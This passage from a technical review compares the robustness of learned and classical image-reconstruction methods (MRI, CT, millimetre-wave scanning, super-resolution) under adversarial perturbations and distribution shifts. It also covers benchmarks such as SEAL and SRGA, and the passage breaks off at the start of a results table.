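where ∇x lists those differences and η is the noise level. Another classical method, ℓ1 minimisation, describes the image as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes, and favours images that need few of them. Both methods add up absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), which pushes most entries to exactly zero. A learned method instead trains a network on pairs of incomplete measurements and good images.

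### Perturbations computed only for networks

Antun and colleagues tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, which reconstructs images from X-ray projections. For each attack they looked for a change r to the image that makes this quantity large:

½‖f(A(x+r)) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term is the squared change in the output, and the second keeps r small. The search uses gradient ascent from a random starting point. In a variant, the true image x replaces f(Ax), so the attack maximises the error of the attacked reconstruction. For AUTOMAP, an MRI network that receives 60% of the frequencies, the two versions of the attack produced visibly different artefacts.

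Barely visible perturbations caused severe artefacts in three of the MRI networks, and one of the CT networks was moderately unstable. Antun and colleagues also stopped the search early to get weaker perturbations for the MRI network Deep MRI. The weakest was invisible, but the reconstruction still contained false structures that would be hard to dismiss as a machine error.

They then gave the perturbed measurements to a classical method that combines total variation with a relative of wavelets, to check whether the problem was too ill-conditioned for any method to solve. The classical method was barely affected, which shows that the perturbed measurements still contained the image. It doesn't show that the classical method is more robust, because the search for the perturbation followed the network's gradient. Suppose one method amplifies horizontal stripes tenfold and another does the same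 to vertical stripes. If both are tested with a perturbation designed for the first, the second will look stable.

Antun and colleagues also controlled the size of the perturbation only indirectly, through the penalty λ, and they presented the damage as pictures. Their results therefore can't show how large each method's error is at a given perturbation size.

### The error bound as a yardstick

Genzel and colleagues addressed both problems. They trained more than 25 networks, attacked total variation as well as the networks, and plotted relative error against relative noise level. Each attack maximised ‖f(Ax+e) − x‖₂ over all perturbations e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η, so the same limit on perturbation size applied to every method.

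These curves can be compared with the guarantee introduced earlier, ‖x − f(y)‖ ≤ C·η, whose bound is a straight line through the origin with slope C. Total variation comes close to such a line on one-dimensional signals made of flat steps, which suit it perfectly. Its error under attack is about 3.3 times the noise, reaching 1.66% at a noise level of 0.5%, 3.36% at 1% and 6.63% at 2%.

A network can't meet this guarantee as written, because it makes some error even without noise. If K is its Lipschitz constant, the triangle inequality gives a weaker bound:

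‖x − f(Ax+e)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + K·η

The curve now starts at the clean error, and K limits how steeply it can rise. A network can therefore do worse than total variation at low noise and better at high noise.

Total variation is harder to attack than a network because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple gradient. Genzel and colleagues treated each iteration of the solver as a network layer and backpropagated through all of them. To keep the computation manageable, they used fewer iterations for the gradient and started the solver from values computed in advance.

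The table shows the average relative error under attack. U-Net cleans up a crude first reconstruction, while ItNet alternates between applying a network and adjusting the image to better match the measurements.

| Test | Noise level | Total variation | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional signals | 0% | 0.00% | 2.53% | 0.45% |
| One-dimensional signals | 2% | 6.63% | 7.29% | 4.50% |
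| One-dimensional signals | 6% | 17.21% | 18.27% | 16.42% |
| Simulated ellipses, MRI | 0% | 0.44% | 2.94% | 1.45% |
| Simulated ellipses, MRI | 3% | 9.96% | 10.88% | 9.37% |
| Simulated ellipses, MRI | 8% | 20.72% | 20.41% | 18.98% |
| Real knees, MRI | 0% | 8.39% | 8.18% | 7.08% |
| Real knees, MRI | 1% | 10.34% | 8.67% | 7.67% |
| Real knees, MRI | 2.5% | 12.96% | 9.84% | 9.20% |

On the signals and ellipses, total variation is the most accurate method without noise, but it loses this advantage over ItNet as the attack gets stronger. On real knee data, both ItNet and U-Net are more accurate than total variation at every noise level. As the noise rises from zero to 2.5%, the error grows by 4.6 percentage points for total variation, 2.1 for ItNet and 1.7 for U-Net. U-Net is the least sensitive by this measure, but ItNet has the smallest error under attack.

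The comparison gives total variation an advantage. Genzel and colleagues adapted its settings to the amount of noise, which someone with a real scan would have to estimate, while each network used the same weights at every noise level.

They also compared attacks with random noise. At a noise level of 8% on the ellipses, random noise gives an error of 5.52% for total variation, 3.72% for U-Net and 2.50% for ItNet. An attack of the same size raises each of these errors by 15 to 17 percentage points, which fits their conclusion that the gap between random noise and attacks is comparable for classical and learned methods. But the attack multiplies the error of total variation by 3.8 and that of ItNet by 7.6. The factor is larger for ItNet because its error under random noise is so much lower.

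Which method appears more robust also depends on the image measure. At the same noise level, ItNet has the higher PSNR under attack (27.13 dB versus 26.37 dB), but total variation has the higher SSIM (0.93 versus 0.88). Genzel and colleagues explain that the attack on total variation produces isolated points, which seem to affect SSIM less than PSNR.

### Noise in the training data

Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier study were unstable because their training did not account for noise. When training their own networks, they added new random noise of varying strength to the measurements each time the network saw them. They also trained one version of ItNet without noise and attacked it on an image of a handwritten digit. Its error rose sharply at an adversarial noise level of about 15%, while the version trained with noise had no such jump. In simulated CT, a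 U-Net trained without noise amplified almost invisible distortions at a noise level of only 1%.

A simplified calculation explains why this could help. If f is linear and the noise e has standard deviation σ in every measurement, the average squared error is

average of ‖f(y+e) − x‖² = ‖f(y) − x‖² + σ²·(sum of the squared singular values of J)

Training with noise therefore penalises amplification in every direction, and the strongest amplification counts most because the penalty squares each one. The earlier linear model amplifies one of 10,000 patterns a hundredfold and halves the rest, so that one pattern contributes 10,000 to a sum of about 12,500, or 80% of the penalty. Tests with random noise rarely reveal this amplification, but training with noise still strongly penalises it.

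Training on real scans doesn't automatically provide this noise. Researchers usually compute the reference image from a complete scan, then delete some of the measurements to create the network's input. The input and the reference image contain the same scanner noise, so the remaining measurements match the reference exactly. The network therefore trains on effectively noise-free data. Genzel and colleagues compare this to an "inverse crime", a term for testing a method on unrealistically perfect simulated data.

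A lack of noise in the training data can't explain everything that Antun and colleagues found. They state that the training data for AUTOMAP included white noise in the measurements, yet AUTOMAP was still unstable. The amount of noise or the architecture may matter.

According to Genzel and colleagues, training with random noise seems to be enough to make these networks resistant to attacks. "Resistant" here can only mean about as resistant as total variation, because on the ellipses their U-Net trained with noise still drops from 41.41 dB under random noise to 26.51 dB under an attack of the same size. The denoisers that Yan and colleagues attacked were also trained on random noise and still lost several decibels.

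### Every method against every perturbation

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) applied each method's perturbations to all the other methods. The test used ten randomly chosen knee images at fourfold acceleration, with measurements from several receiver coils, as is common in hospitals. The perturbations were up to 8% of the size of the measurements.

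They compared four methods. U-net is a simple trained network, and VarNet was the best network on this dataset at the time. The third method was ℓ1 minimisation with wavelets. The fourth, ConvDecoder, is a network that uses no training data. It starts with random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of a single scan, and its structure favours plausible images.

Perturbations designed for U-net had only a mild effect on ℓ1 minimisation, as Antun and colleagues had found with their networks. But perturbations designed for ℓ1 minimisation significantly damaged ℓ1 reconstructions and had only a mild effect on U-net. Testing with only these perturbations would have led to the opposite conclusion, that classical methods are fragile and networks stable.

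Darestani and colleagues attacked ℓ1 minimisation without treating its solver as a network. With x for the true image, x̂ for a candidate reconstruction and z for the perturbation, they minimised

½‖Ax̂ − (Ax + z)‖² + λ‖Hx̂‖₁ − β‖x̂ − x‖²

over x̂ and z together. H computes the wavelet description of the image. The first two terms are the usual objective of ℓ1 minimisation, applied to perturbed measurements, and the last rewards a reconstruction that is far from the truth. They then discarded x̂, ran ordinary ℓ1 minimisation on Ax + z, and measured the damage to that result. The damage is therefore real, but a different search might have found more. The attacks on the trained networks used projected gradient descent and maximised output shift, so the searches differed in both method and objective.

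In the ellipse experiment described earlier, a perturbation computed for a network transferred to total variation, but Genzel and colleagues found that perturbations computed for total variation did not transfer to the networks. Failure to transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence about transfer in the other.

### When a weak attack looks like a robust method

On average over the ten knee images, ConvDecoder looks slightly more robust than U-net and ℓ1 minimisation, which look slightly more robust than VarNet. Darestani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking. Because the search is non-convex and can stop at a local maximum, it may come closer to the worst case for some methods than for others. If the worst possible error is 12% for two methods, but the search finds 11.5% for one and 9% for the other, the second looks more robust only because the attack on it was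 weaker.

*Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a later review, reports that Darestani and colleagues showed networks to be more robust than traditional methods. For adversarial perturbations, however, Darestani and colleagues claimed only that they did not find the networks to be more sensitive.

To prove that a network is more robust than total variation, researchers would need an upper limit on the network's worst error and a lower limit on total variation's. Attacks provide only lower limits, so failed attacks on a network don't prove that it is safe, though one successful attack on a classical method is enough to show that it is vulnerable. Upper limits have been proved for some classical methods, provided that the image has few enough jumps or can be built from few enough wavelets, but Genzel and colleagues had no such guarantee for their networks.

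Two details make the results of Genzel and colleagues more convincing. On the ellipses, their attack ran for 1,000 steps against networks and 250 against total variation, with the same number of random starts. On the real knees, it ran for 250 steps against both, so a shorter search can't explain why the networks did well in either test. The same kind of attack also found a serious instability in the ItNet trained without noise, which shows that it can detect one. It could still have missed a weakness that gradient searches are bad at finding.

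### When the measurements are the weak point

Some vulnerability comes from the scan and would affect any method. In their main knee experiment, Genzel and colleagues measured frequencies along 50 radial lines, about 17% of the total. They also tested the vertical-line pattern from the original fastMRI competition, the source of the knee data. Although that pattern covers more of the frequencies, about 23%, both a network and total variation produced more artefacts under attack, and these were shaped like lines. Vertical sampling lines barely capture some vertical features of the image.

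Genzel and colleagues connect this result to *The troublesome kernel* (2020), a follow-up to the work of Antun and colleagues. The follow-up explains instability using the kernel of A, which is the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged. For example, suppose two images are 10 units apart, but their measurements are only 0.5 apart. A method that reconstructs both images exactly must turn a change of 0.5 into a change of 10, a gain of 20. A method with a lower gain must get at least one of the images wrong. This applies equally to networks and to ℓ1 minimisation.

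*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, notes that no method can guarantee perfect accuracy, perfect stability and freedom from false details at once. It recommends similar caution with learned and conventional ways of speeding up scans.

### A test outside medicine

*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) compared five classical and five learned algorithms for the kind of scanner that airports use to look for weapons under clothing. The scanner sends out radio waves and reconstructs an image from the echoes. In the attack, a nearby transmitter adds its own signal to those echoes. The researchers recorded real echoes and attack signals, then simulated the attacks.

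They optimised the attack signal separately for each algorithm. One attack was meant to conceal the object by producing a blank image, and another to replace it with a different object. They repeated each attack with ten real objects and ten target images. The table shows the average results for the five algorithms in each group when the attack signal had a tenth of the power of the scanner's. Under attack, a robust algorithm's output stays similar to the clean output and unlike the attacker's target.

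| Attack | Algorithms | PSNR to clean output | SSIM to clean output | PSNR to target | SSIM to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | Classical | 19.7 dB | 0.19 | 34.9 dB | 0.74 |
| Conceal | Learned | 22.6 dB | 0.59 | 13.6 dB | 0.17 |
| Swap | Classical | 13.0 dB | 0.36 | 40.9 dB | 0.87 |
| Swap | Learned | 23.7 dB | 0.74 | 20.9 dB | 0.69 |

The learned algorithms look more robust in every column, and Dorje and colleagues conclude that they are. The evidence is less clear for concealment, where one learned algorithm, RMIST, accounts for nearly all of the difference in PSNR to the clean output. Without RMIST, the learned average is 19.8 dB, almost the same as the classical average, so the attacks moved both groups' outputs about equally far from the clean output. However, they pushed the classical outputs much closer to the blank target. The SSIM advantage remains at 0.59 without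 RMIST.

For the swap attack, Dorje and colleagues calculated PSNR and SSIM only in the region around the object. The backgrounds are similar in all the images, so even an obvious change to the object could have little effect on a score for the whole image. If the region fills 5% of the image and the rest stays identical, the MSE over the whole image is 20 times smaller than in the region, and the PSNR is 13 dB higher. The swap scores are therefore not directly comparable with the concealment scores.

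As in MRI, the attacks may not have been equally strong. Back-projection, the simplest of the classical algorithms, is linear, so finding the best attack signal for it is a least-squares problem, which has no false maxima or minima. The attacked output matched the swap target almost perfectly, at 84 dB. Finding the best signal for a deep network is a non-convex problem, so some of the networks' apparent robustness may come from a less successful search.

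A test with random signals avoids this objection because it needs no search. When the random signals had ten times the power of the scanner's signal, the average PSNR relative to the clean output was about 3 dB for the classical algorithms and 14 dB for the learned ones. This supports the conclusion that the learned algorithms are less sensitive, though a signal that strong is not a small perturbation.

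Three of the five learned algorithms worked on simulated data but not on the real measurements, so it is fairer to compare only the other two, RMIST and a vision transformer, with the classical algorithms. Under the weaker swap attack, both had a higher PSNR relative to their clean outputs than any classical algorithm, but two classical algorithms had a higher SSIM than the transformer. Under the weaker concealment attack, the transformer's PSNR was 21.4 dB, compared with 22.1 dB for the range-migration algorithm, a classical method.

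## How is robustness to unfamiliar degradations measured?

Restoration models often have to process images with blur, noise or compression that their training data did not contain. To measure robustness to such degradations, researchers degrade the same photographs in many ways, restore them with the model, and track how the quality changes. Even the best possible model produces worse results as the damage increases, so researchers also need to know the best achievable score in each condition.

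### Severity curves

A severity curve plots restoration quality against the strength of one degradation. Quality is measured by comparing the restored image with the reference image, using PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Super-Resolution Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) drew such curves across 16 widths of Gaussian blur, from 0.5 to 8, and 10 noise levels, from 5 to 50, with 800 small image patches for each condition. They trained one copy of SRResNet, a super-resolution network, on shrunken photographs without added blur. Its PSNR was highest on inputs of that kind and fell quickly as the blur grew. A second copy, trained on blur widths up to 4, lost PSNR much more slowly.

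The result depends on the range the curve covers. In the same test, DAN, a network designed for unknown blur, did well up to a width of 3, then deteriorated sharply. *LightBSR*, a 2025 paper on a small super-resolution network, tests its network and competitors at widths of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, which are just outside the training range, so the test can't reveal a collapse at a width of 8. *Fill2SR* (2026) uses three levels that combine stronger blur, noise and compression with greater enlargement. These combinations are closer to real damage, but a drop in performance between two levels can't be traced to any one cause.

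The test must use the same photographs at every strength of degradation. Liu and colleagues found that one network's PSNR was lower on Urban100 with a blur width of 2 than on BSDS100 with a width of 4. When they alternated between two image collections along a single curve, PSNR went up and down as the blur increased.

A curve also covers only the degradations that the researcher chose. In *Robust Unpaired Single Image Super-Resolution of Faces*, Goswami and Rajagopalan (2022) search for the worst degradation instead. They first train a network to imitate the damage in real low-quality faces. A list of random numbers determines the exact damage, and they then search for the numbers that maximize the super-resolution network's squared error. The search needs no perturbation budget as long as the degradation network preserves the face's content, which its training encourages but does not guarantee.

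### Separating difficulty from lack of robustness

Much of a denoiser's fall in quality under stronger noise can be unavoidable. Suppose each pixel is an independent, normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The best denoiser multiplies each pixel's distance from the average by 40²/(40² + 20²) = 0.8, which gives an RMS error of 17.9 grey levels. If the noise rises to 40, the best factor is 0.5 and the error is 28.3, so even an ideal denoiser loses 4.0 dB. A denoiser that keeps using 0.8 has an error of 33.0 and loses 5.3 dB, of which only 1.3 dB comes from not being adjusted for the stronger noise.

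Training a second model on the new condition separates the two parts. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, define the gap for a model trained on condition P and tested on condition Q as

gap = score(trained on Q, tested on Q) − score(trained on P, tested on Q)

Both scores come from the same test images, so their difficulty largely cancels out. The table shows SSIM scores for U-Net in MRI reconstruction.

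| Shift from P to Q | Trained on Q | Trained on P | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans to brain scans | 0.9187 | 0.8521 | 0.0666 |
| One hospital's knee scans to another's | 0.7164 | 0.6830 | 0.0334 |
| One type of image contrast to another | 0.9026 | 0.8506 | 0.0520 |
| Fourfold to twofold acceleration | 0.9004 | 0.8385 | 0.0619 |
| Ordinary knee scans to especially difficult ones | 0.6865 | 0.6861 | 0.0004 |

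Raw scores would be misleading here. The knee-trained network scores far higher on brains than on the difficult knees, but on brains it falls well short of a network trained on brain images, while on the difficult knees a network trained on similar images does almost no better. Twofold acceleration provides more measurements than fourfold, which should make the task easier, but a network trained at fourfold still performs much worse at twofold than one trained at twofold.

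The gap depends on how good the second model is. If there is little training data for the new condition, the second model will be weak and the gap will look small. This could affect the comparison between hospitals, because its second dataset, a public Stanford collection, contained only 18 knee volumes when researchers retrieved it for an earlier study.

The second model can also change when researchers try to improve robustness. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues adjusted a network's weights for each new scan so that its output agreed better with the measurements. For the shift from knees to brains, this reduced the gap by 98.6%, from 0.0666 to 0.0009. They adjusted both networks this way, which raised the brain-trained network's score from 0.9187 to 0.9234. The knee-trained network reached 0.9225, which is also higher than the brain-trained network's original score.

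An easier remedy is to compare every model with the same simple method. Suppose a network's PSNR falls from 30 to 25 dB as blur increases, and bicubic interpolation's falls from 27 to 24 dB. The network has lost 5 dB, but its advantage over interpolation has shrunk by only 2 dB. Corruption error for classifiers uses a fixed baseline in a similar way. However, the baseline may perform unusually well or badly on a particular degradation, which changes every model's relative score.

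### Similar losses across MRI methods

In their 2021 study, Darestani and colleagues tested the four MRI methods from the earlier attack comparison under three distribution shifts. Two of these methods, ℓ1 minimisation and ConvDecoder, do not learn from training images, but they have settings, such as the weight λ on the wavelet term, that the researchers tuned on the original data.

The first shift was from the fastMRI knee scans to the Stanford ones, which have thinner slices, more noise and a different recording method. All the methods lost a similar amount of SSIM. The study plots these scores instead of listing them, but the 2022 table gives a rough size for U-Net's loss. Its SSIM was 0.0334 lower when it was trained on data from a different hospital than the test data. This figure excludes any loss caused by more difficult images.

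The second shift was between knees and brains, with 100 test images of each. For each method, Darestani and colleagues compared a version trained or tuned on the wrong anatomy with one prepared on the right anatomy. The losses were again similar across methods. When they tested each model on both anatomies, all the models scored higher on brains, because brain images are easier to reconstruct. A network trained on knees can therefore score higher on brains than on knees and still do worse than a network trained on brains.

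To test the third shift, difficult images, they reconstructed 995 knee images with a fifth method and kept the 100 with the lowest SSIM. Using a separate method avoided selecting images that were difficult only for one of the methods under test. All four methods did worse on this set by a similar amount. These images contain more fine detail, and an accelerated scan skips many of the frequencies that record it. The 0.0004 gap in the table confirms that difficulty caused nearly all of the fall.

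Across the three tests, methods that did better on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too. Equal losses in SSIM can reflect different amounts of damage, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the distance from a perfect score, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 increases it by a quarter. The methods also differed in the kinds of errors they made. After the shift from knee scans to brain scans, U-Net and VarNet produced false repeating patterns in some images. ℓ1 minimisation produced such patterns with or without the shift, and ConvDecoder was more stable.

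Darestani and colleagues also made a correction that favours VarNet. The Stanford scans have a lower frequency resolution, which VarNet handles badly, so they increased the resolution of its inputs by hand to isolate the other differences between the datasets. A hospital that used VarNet without this correction would see a larger loss in performance.

### SEAL and acceptance rates

In super-resolution of real photographs, ten kinds of damage at ten strengths each, applied in any order, give 10! × 10¹⁰, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, possible degradations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *SEAL* that a small random sample of these can give unreliable rankings. They drew two samples of 100 random combinations and applied each to the Set14 photographs. On the first sample, the network RealESRNet scored 23.54 dB and the network BSRNet scored 23.39 dB. On the second, BSRNet scored higher, with 22.98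 dB to RealESRNet's 22.80 dB.

SEAL replaces the random sample with representative cases:

1. Damage one photograph in 10,000 random ways.
2. Describe each result by a histogram with 768 values, and group similar histograms into 100 clusters.
3. Take the degradation at the centre of each cluster and apply it to a set of test photographs. This gives 100 test sets.
4. For each degradation, train a small network and a large network on that degradation alone. The small network's score is the acceptance line, and the large network's score is the excellence line.
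5. Compare the model under test with both lines on each test set.

The acceptance rate is the share of the 100 cases in which the model scores above the acceptance line. A second measure, the relative performance ratio, records by how much:

RPR = σ((Q − Qₐ) / (Qₑ − Qₐ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Q is the model's score, Qₐ is the acceptance line and Qₑ is the excellence line. A model on the acceptance line gets 0.5, and one on the excellence line gets 0.73. If the acceptance line is 22 dB and the excellence line is 23 dB, a model at 22.5 dB gets 0.62.

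The results below are from testing four networks on damaged versions of Set14. All four were trained to minimise pixel error. RealESRNet-GD is a variant of RealESRNet, and SwinIR is a transformer.

| Network | Average PSNR | Acceptance rate, PSNR | Acceptance rate, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSRNet | 22.77 dB | 59% | 76% |
| RealESRNet-GD | 22.82 dB | 43% | 69% |
| SwinIR | 22.61 dB | 41% | 84% |
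| RealESRNet | 22.67 dB | 27% | 91% |

RealESRNet-GD has the highest average PSNR, but BSRNet outperforms the small networks in more cases. Three of the four larger networks have a lower PSNR than the small networks in most cases. This is possible because each small network was trained for a single known degradation, while the larger networks have to handle all of them.

RealESRNet moves from last place to first when SSIM is the image measure, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the sharpened reference images used in its training. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the choice of image measure as much as an average score does.

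The choice of degradations can also change which model ranks higher. On photographs from the DIV2K collection with random degradations, RealESRNet's average PSNR was 0.16 dB higher than BSRNet's. On the same collection with the 100 representative degradations, BSRNet's was 0.31 dB higher, and its acceptance rate was 55%, compared with 15% for RealESRNet. Because the ranking reversed even by average PSNR, the use of the acceptance rate does not fully explain the change.

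SEAL also uses the spread of the RPR values, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as a sign of how steady a model is. A small spread is good only if the model also passes the acceptance line. DASR, a network designed mainly for blur, has a spread of only 0.01 because it fails in all 100 cases. The official ranking avoids this problem by removing models with an acceptance rate below 25% before comparing spreads.

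Each cluster counts equally, however common its damage is in practice, so an acceptance rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a person's photographs will turn out well. The clusters depend on the photograph used in step 1, and this can change the ranking. Among networks trained with GAN methods, MMRealSR ranked ahead of SwinIR when the clusters came from one photograph, because their acceptance rates were almost equal and MMRealSR had the smaller spread. With clusters from five photographs, SwinIR ranked first because its acceptance rate was 86% and MMRealSR's was 75%.

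### SRGA and feature statistics

Liu and colleagues offer a measure that uses neither reference images nor the restored images themselves. SRGA, their generalisation index for super-resolution, tests whether a network processes unfamiliar inputs in much the same way as familiar ones. The calculation needs a reference set of inputs that the network handles well and a test set with the new degradation:

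1. Run the network on both sets and record the features just before its output layer.
2. Compress the features of each image to 300 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most.
3. Pool the numbers from each set and fit a bell-like curve to them. The curve has a width σ and a shape α, where 2 gives a normal distribution and smaller values give a sharper peak.
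4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two curves. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart.
5. Convert it to SRGA = log₁₀(D + 10⁻⁵) + 5.

Identical curves give an SRGA of 0, and beyond the lowest values each tenfold increase in D adds about 1. Liu and colleagues describe values below 2 as good generalisation, 2 to 3 as mediocre, and above 3 as poor. These thresholds correspond to fairly small changes in the curves. With the shape fixed at 0.74, close to the value for SwinIR, reducing the width by 5% gives an SRGA of 2.0 and reducing it by 15% gives 3.0.

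The table shows average values, with inputs without added damage as the reference set. The camera photographs were taken by changing a lens's focal length, and the internet photographs have many kinds of real damage.

| Network | Blur | Noise | Camera photographs | Internet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet, no added damage in training | 3.64 | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.83 |
| SRResNet, blur and noise in training | 2.98 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 3.74 |
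| BSRNet | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| RealESRNet | 2.34 | 1.57 | 2.79 | 3.77 |
| SwinIR, GAN version | 1.64 | 2.00 | 3.38 | 3.66 |

Adding blur and noise to the training data improves SRResNet's SRGA values on blurred and noisy inputs, as expected of a valid measure. All 13 networks in the full comparison have values above 3.6 on internet photographs. RealESRNet has better SRGA values than BSRNet on three of the four kinds of input, whereas SEAL ranks BSRNet first by PSNR. The two methods use different degradations, and SEAL measures accuracy while SRGA measures consistency.

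Consistency alone can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues added very strong noise, the SRGA of SwinIR's GAN version improved although its PSNR kept falling. The network had turned the noise into sharp, realistic texture that did not match the true image. Liu and colleagues consider it a strength that SRGA detects this behaviour, since the output looked plausible. The lower PSNR is the better guide for anyone who needs the true image. A network whose features never changed would have a perfect SRGA of 0, just as a constant grey output has no output shift. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking image quality first and using SRGA to compare models of similar quality.

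Pooling the features also discards information. Two sets of features can differ for every image and still produce the same curve, so a low SRGA doesn't prove that the network treated the two sets of images alike. But pooling also makes the measure less sensitive to what the photographs show. When Liu and colleagues alternated between the two image collections, SRGA still rose with the blur while PSNR fluctuated. SRGA also barely changed when they made the inputs up to 10 grey levels darker or 20 levels brighter.

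### Real photographs without a reference image

Without a reference image, researchers can't calculate PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, but they can still use FID, which needs no matching pairs. Goswami and Rajagopalan, for example, had 15,000 degraded test faces from one collection and good photographs of other people from three others. They could use FID to compare the set of restored faces with the set of photographs.

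As in the earlier example of shuffled faces, the FID would not show whether any one restoration is right. If a model turned a single face into a blank rectangle, the average of each feature would change by only 1/15,000 as much as that feature changed for the face itself. The FID also depends on the choice of good photographs. If they are studio portraits and the degraded faces come from crowds, even perfect restorations would have an FID above zero.

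No-reference quality scores avoid one of these problems because they rate each image separately. Some, such as NIQE, use hand-designed statistics of natural images, while others, such as MUSIQ and MANIQA, use neural networks trained on human ratings. *Fill2SR* reports scores from such networks for its real photographs. These scores estimate how good an image looks, so they can't show that a sharp, plausible face belongs to the wrong person.

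These scores don't always measure appearance well either. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six of them with human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. NIQE reached 0.164, MANIQA 0.361, MUSIQ 0.376, and the best of the six, DeQA-Score, 0.409. A scorer that Yin and colleagues trained on their own ratings reached 0.662, but it had an advantage because its training and test images came from the same 20 restoration models.

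Severity curves based on NIQE can also be misleading, because they can make a network seem to do better with more blur. Liu and colleagues found that for one version of SRResNet, NIQE, where lower is better, rose until the blur width reached 4 and then suddenly dropped. Some restorations at a width of 3.5 got a worse score than blurrier ones at 4 and 4.5.

### Tests of diffusion and all-in-one models

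Yin and colleagues also ran one of the broadest recent comparisons. They gave 354 damaged images to 20 models, most of them based on diffusion, and 56 people rated the results. The damage was real in 207 of the images, such as that in old film and surveillance footage. The overall score ran from 0 to 4, with 2 as the threshold for an acceptable result.

Diffusion models had the highest average scores across the types of damage. Motion blur, old film, low light and surveillance footage were difficult for all groups of models. General-purpose image generators sometimes matched the diffusion models, but their results varied much more, and in some cases they changed the picture's content. Older models trained with GAN methods or for high PSNR rarely scored as high, but their worst results were usually better than those of the general-purpose generators.

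These averages do not separate the difficulty of the inputs from the robustness of the models, because there is no score from a model trained specifically for old film to compare against. Yin and colleagues suggest that such inputs lack the necessary information. Scores also depend on a model's settings. Changing those of DiffBIR, a diffusion restorer, raised its average score for hands and feet from 2.59 to 2.82 but lowered its score for aerial views from 2.40 to 1.80, below the acceptable level.

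All-in-one models handle several kinds of damage with one network. Developers usually test new ones on unfamiliar damage, but they mean different things by "unfamiliar". *Your Pre-trained Diffusion Model Secretly Knows Restoration* (2026) tests separately on familiar datasets, new datasets with familiar kinds of damage, and mixed or entirely new damage, such as photographs from a camera behind a phone screen. *Unifying Heterogeneous Degradations* (2026) tests combinations of two or three kinds of damage, such as rain with haze in low light. *Bridging Degradation Discrimination and Generation for Universal Image Restoration* (2026) uses real photographs and no-reference scores, so its claim of robustness depends on how reliable those scores are.

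*Learning Continuous Wasserstein Barycenter Space for Generalized All-in-One Image Restoration* (2026) varies the training instead of the test. It trains models on five, four, three and two kinds of damage, then tests them on kinds absent from training. If the test images stay the same, a fall in quality cannot come from harder images. The paper reports the smallest fall for its own model, BaryIR.

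A higher score on unfamiliar damage is weaker evidence. *Bend the Basics* (2026) trains its model, FIT, on rain, haze, blur, Gaussian noise and low light, then tests it on other damage without further training. The table compares the PSNR of FIT with that of another model, JIT.

| Unfamiliar damage | JIT | FIT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression | 27.63 dB | 28.11 dB | 0.48 dB |
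| Real camera noise | 29.21 dB | 29.78 dB | 0.57 dB |
| Defocus blur | 23.41 dB | 23.94 dB | 0.53 dB |

FIT restores all three kinds of damage better. Whether it is also more robust depends on its lead on familiar damage. If that lead is also about 0.5 dB, FIT is better on both familiar and unfamiliar damage, but unfamiliar damage lowers both models' scores by about the same amount.

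## When does an image distance give the wrong verdict?

An image distance can mislead in two ways. A small but important error may barely change it, because PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all average over the whole image. If the distance comes from a neural network, someone can also alter an image to improve its score without making it look better.

### A false detail in a large image

Suppose a restored grey image of 512 × 512 pixels has a PSNR of 30 dB against the true image, which corresponds to an MSE of 65.03. A false spot of 10 × 10 pixels then appears, 50 grey levels brighter than it should be. The spot adds 100 × 50² = 250,000 to the total squared error. Spread over 262,144 pixels, this raises the MSE by 0.95, and the PSNR becomes

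30 − 10·log₁₀(65.98/65.03) ≈ 29.94 dB

A slight blur that raises the RMS error by 5% everywhere would lower the PSNR by 0.42 dB, seven times as much as the false spot does. PSNR therefore ranks the image with the spot above the slightly blurred one. If the spot were the only error in the image, the PSNR would be 48.3 dB. The PSNR over the spot's 100 pixels alone is about 14 dB.

SSIM dilutes the error in the same way. An 11 × 11 window overlaps the spot at 400 of its roughly 252,000 positions. Even if SSIM fell from 0.9 to 0 at all of them, the average would drop by only 0.0014.

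### Details inserted into MRI scans

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make networks draw a chosen false detail. They took the clean reconstruction of each scan, drew a short white line at its centre, and used the result as a target. Their attack changes the measurements to minimise

(mean squared difference from the target inside the line's region) + (mean squared difference from the clean output everywhere else)

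The separate means give the small region as much weight as the rest of the image. With a single mean over all pixels, the line would hardly count, for the same reason that it hardly affects PSNR.

The attack ran for 150 gradient steps against pretrained U-Net and VarNet models, on knee and brain scans from fastMRI. It could change each measurement by at most 10⁻⁶, which is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the raw data. A more informative measure is the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), the RMS difference as a fraction of the image's signal level. The NRMSE was only 1 to 2% between images computed directly from the clean and perturbed measurements, without a network.

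The table gives average scores. "Inputs" compares those directly computed images, and "outputs" compares the networks' clean and attacked reconstructions.

| Network | Scans | PSNR, inputs | PSNR, outputs | NRMSE, outputs | SSIM, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
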